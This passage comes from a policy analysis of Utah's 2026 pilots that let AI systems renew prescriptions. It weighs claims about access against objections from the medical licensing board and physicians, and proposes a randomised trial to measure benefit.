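Supporters mainly argue that the pilots would improve access to care. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), officials and company executives say that faster renewals would prevent lapses in treatment, avoid hospital visits and give doctors more time for difficult cases. Doctronic adds in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. Nolla's chief executive similarly argues that AI prescribing would help people who would otherwise go without care.

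The shortage is real, but it doesn't show what Doctronic's users would do without the AI. According to the same proposal, the company has more than 100 doctors in Utah and charges $39 for a video visit. For many patients, the alternative is therefore a video visit with a doctor, possibly the same day. The access argument still applies to patients who can't afford $39 or would put off the visit until their pills ran out. It is weaker for Nolla's patients because untreated mild acne is seldom dangerous, though mistakes in treating it are seldom dangerous either.

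Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it started. They argued that a renewal is a medical decision, because a doctor uses it to adjust doses, look for side effects and check that the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment may stay on outdated or poor treatment for years.

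In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the state refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal. It added that the AI had to make a full assessment and pass complex cases to a doctor, and it invited the board to review the pilot's data. This answer was reasonable for the first stage, but it won't apply in the second, when the AI's renewals go out before a doctor sees them.

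The American College of Physicians opposes that step until there is independent evidence that the AI is safe and effective. It noted that reviewers had rejected some of the renewals the AI approved, or had asked for more information. It also objected that high agreement between the AI and doctors doesn't show that the AI is safe for every kind of patient. In Doctronic's own research on 500 urgent care cases, its AI and the doctors chose the same treatment plan 99.2 percent of the time, but the same leading diagnosis only 81 percent of the time. An AI and a doctor can agree on a plan and still misunderstand what is wrong, and those cases didn't test renewals.

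Some pharmacists have found the system convenient, according to the state. But a pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026), a trade publication, said it would not be prudent to let an AI authorise renewals, especially for mental health. Doctronic's list includes several antidepressants. A patient whose depression is getting worse may report on a form that nothing has changed, but a doctor who knows her might notice.

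About three months into the pilot, the state had recorded no serious safety incidents, but it also had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later stages. Testing safety first makes sense, but the AI saves doctors little time while they still approve every renewal, so most of the benefit that supporters expect can appear only after supervision loosens. The state may therefore have to decide whether to accept more risk before it knows how much patients benefit.

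Brian Anderson, head of the industry group Coalition for Health AI, thinks the main obstacle to medical AI is less policy than a lack of proof that the tools work (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*). By early October 2026, Utah had signed contracts with two large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, to test tools and report back (KPCW, 2026, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*).

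One of these health systems could supply the missing comparison by offering AI renewals to a random half of the patients whose prescriptions are about to run out, then using pharmacy records to count how many in each half run out of medicine. If 20 percent normally do, a trial with about 900 patients in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 15 percent. That is only somewhat more people than Doctronic's first two stages cover. The trial would be far too small to detect a rise in strokes or serious bleeding, so the state would have to keep tracking those in hospital records for as long as the AI prescribes.
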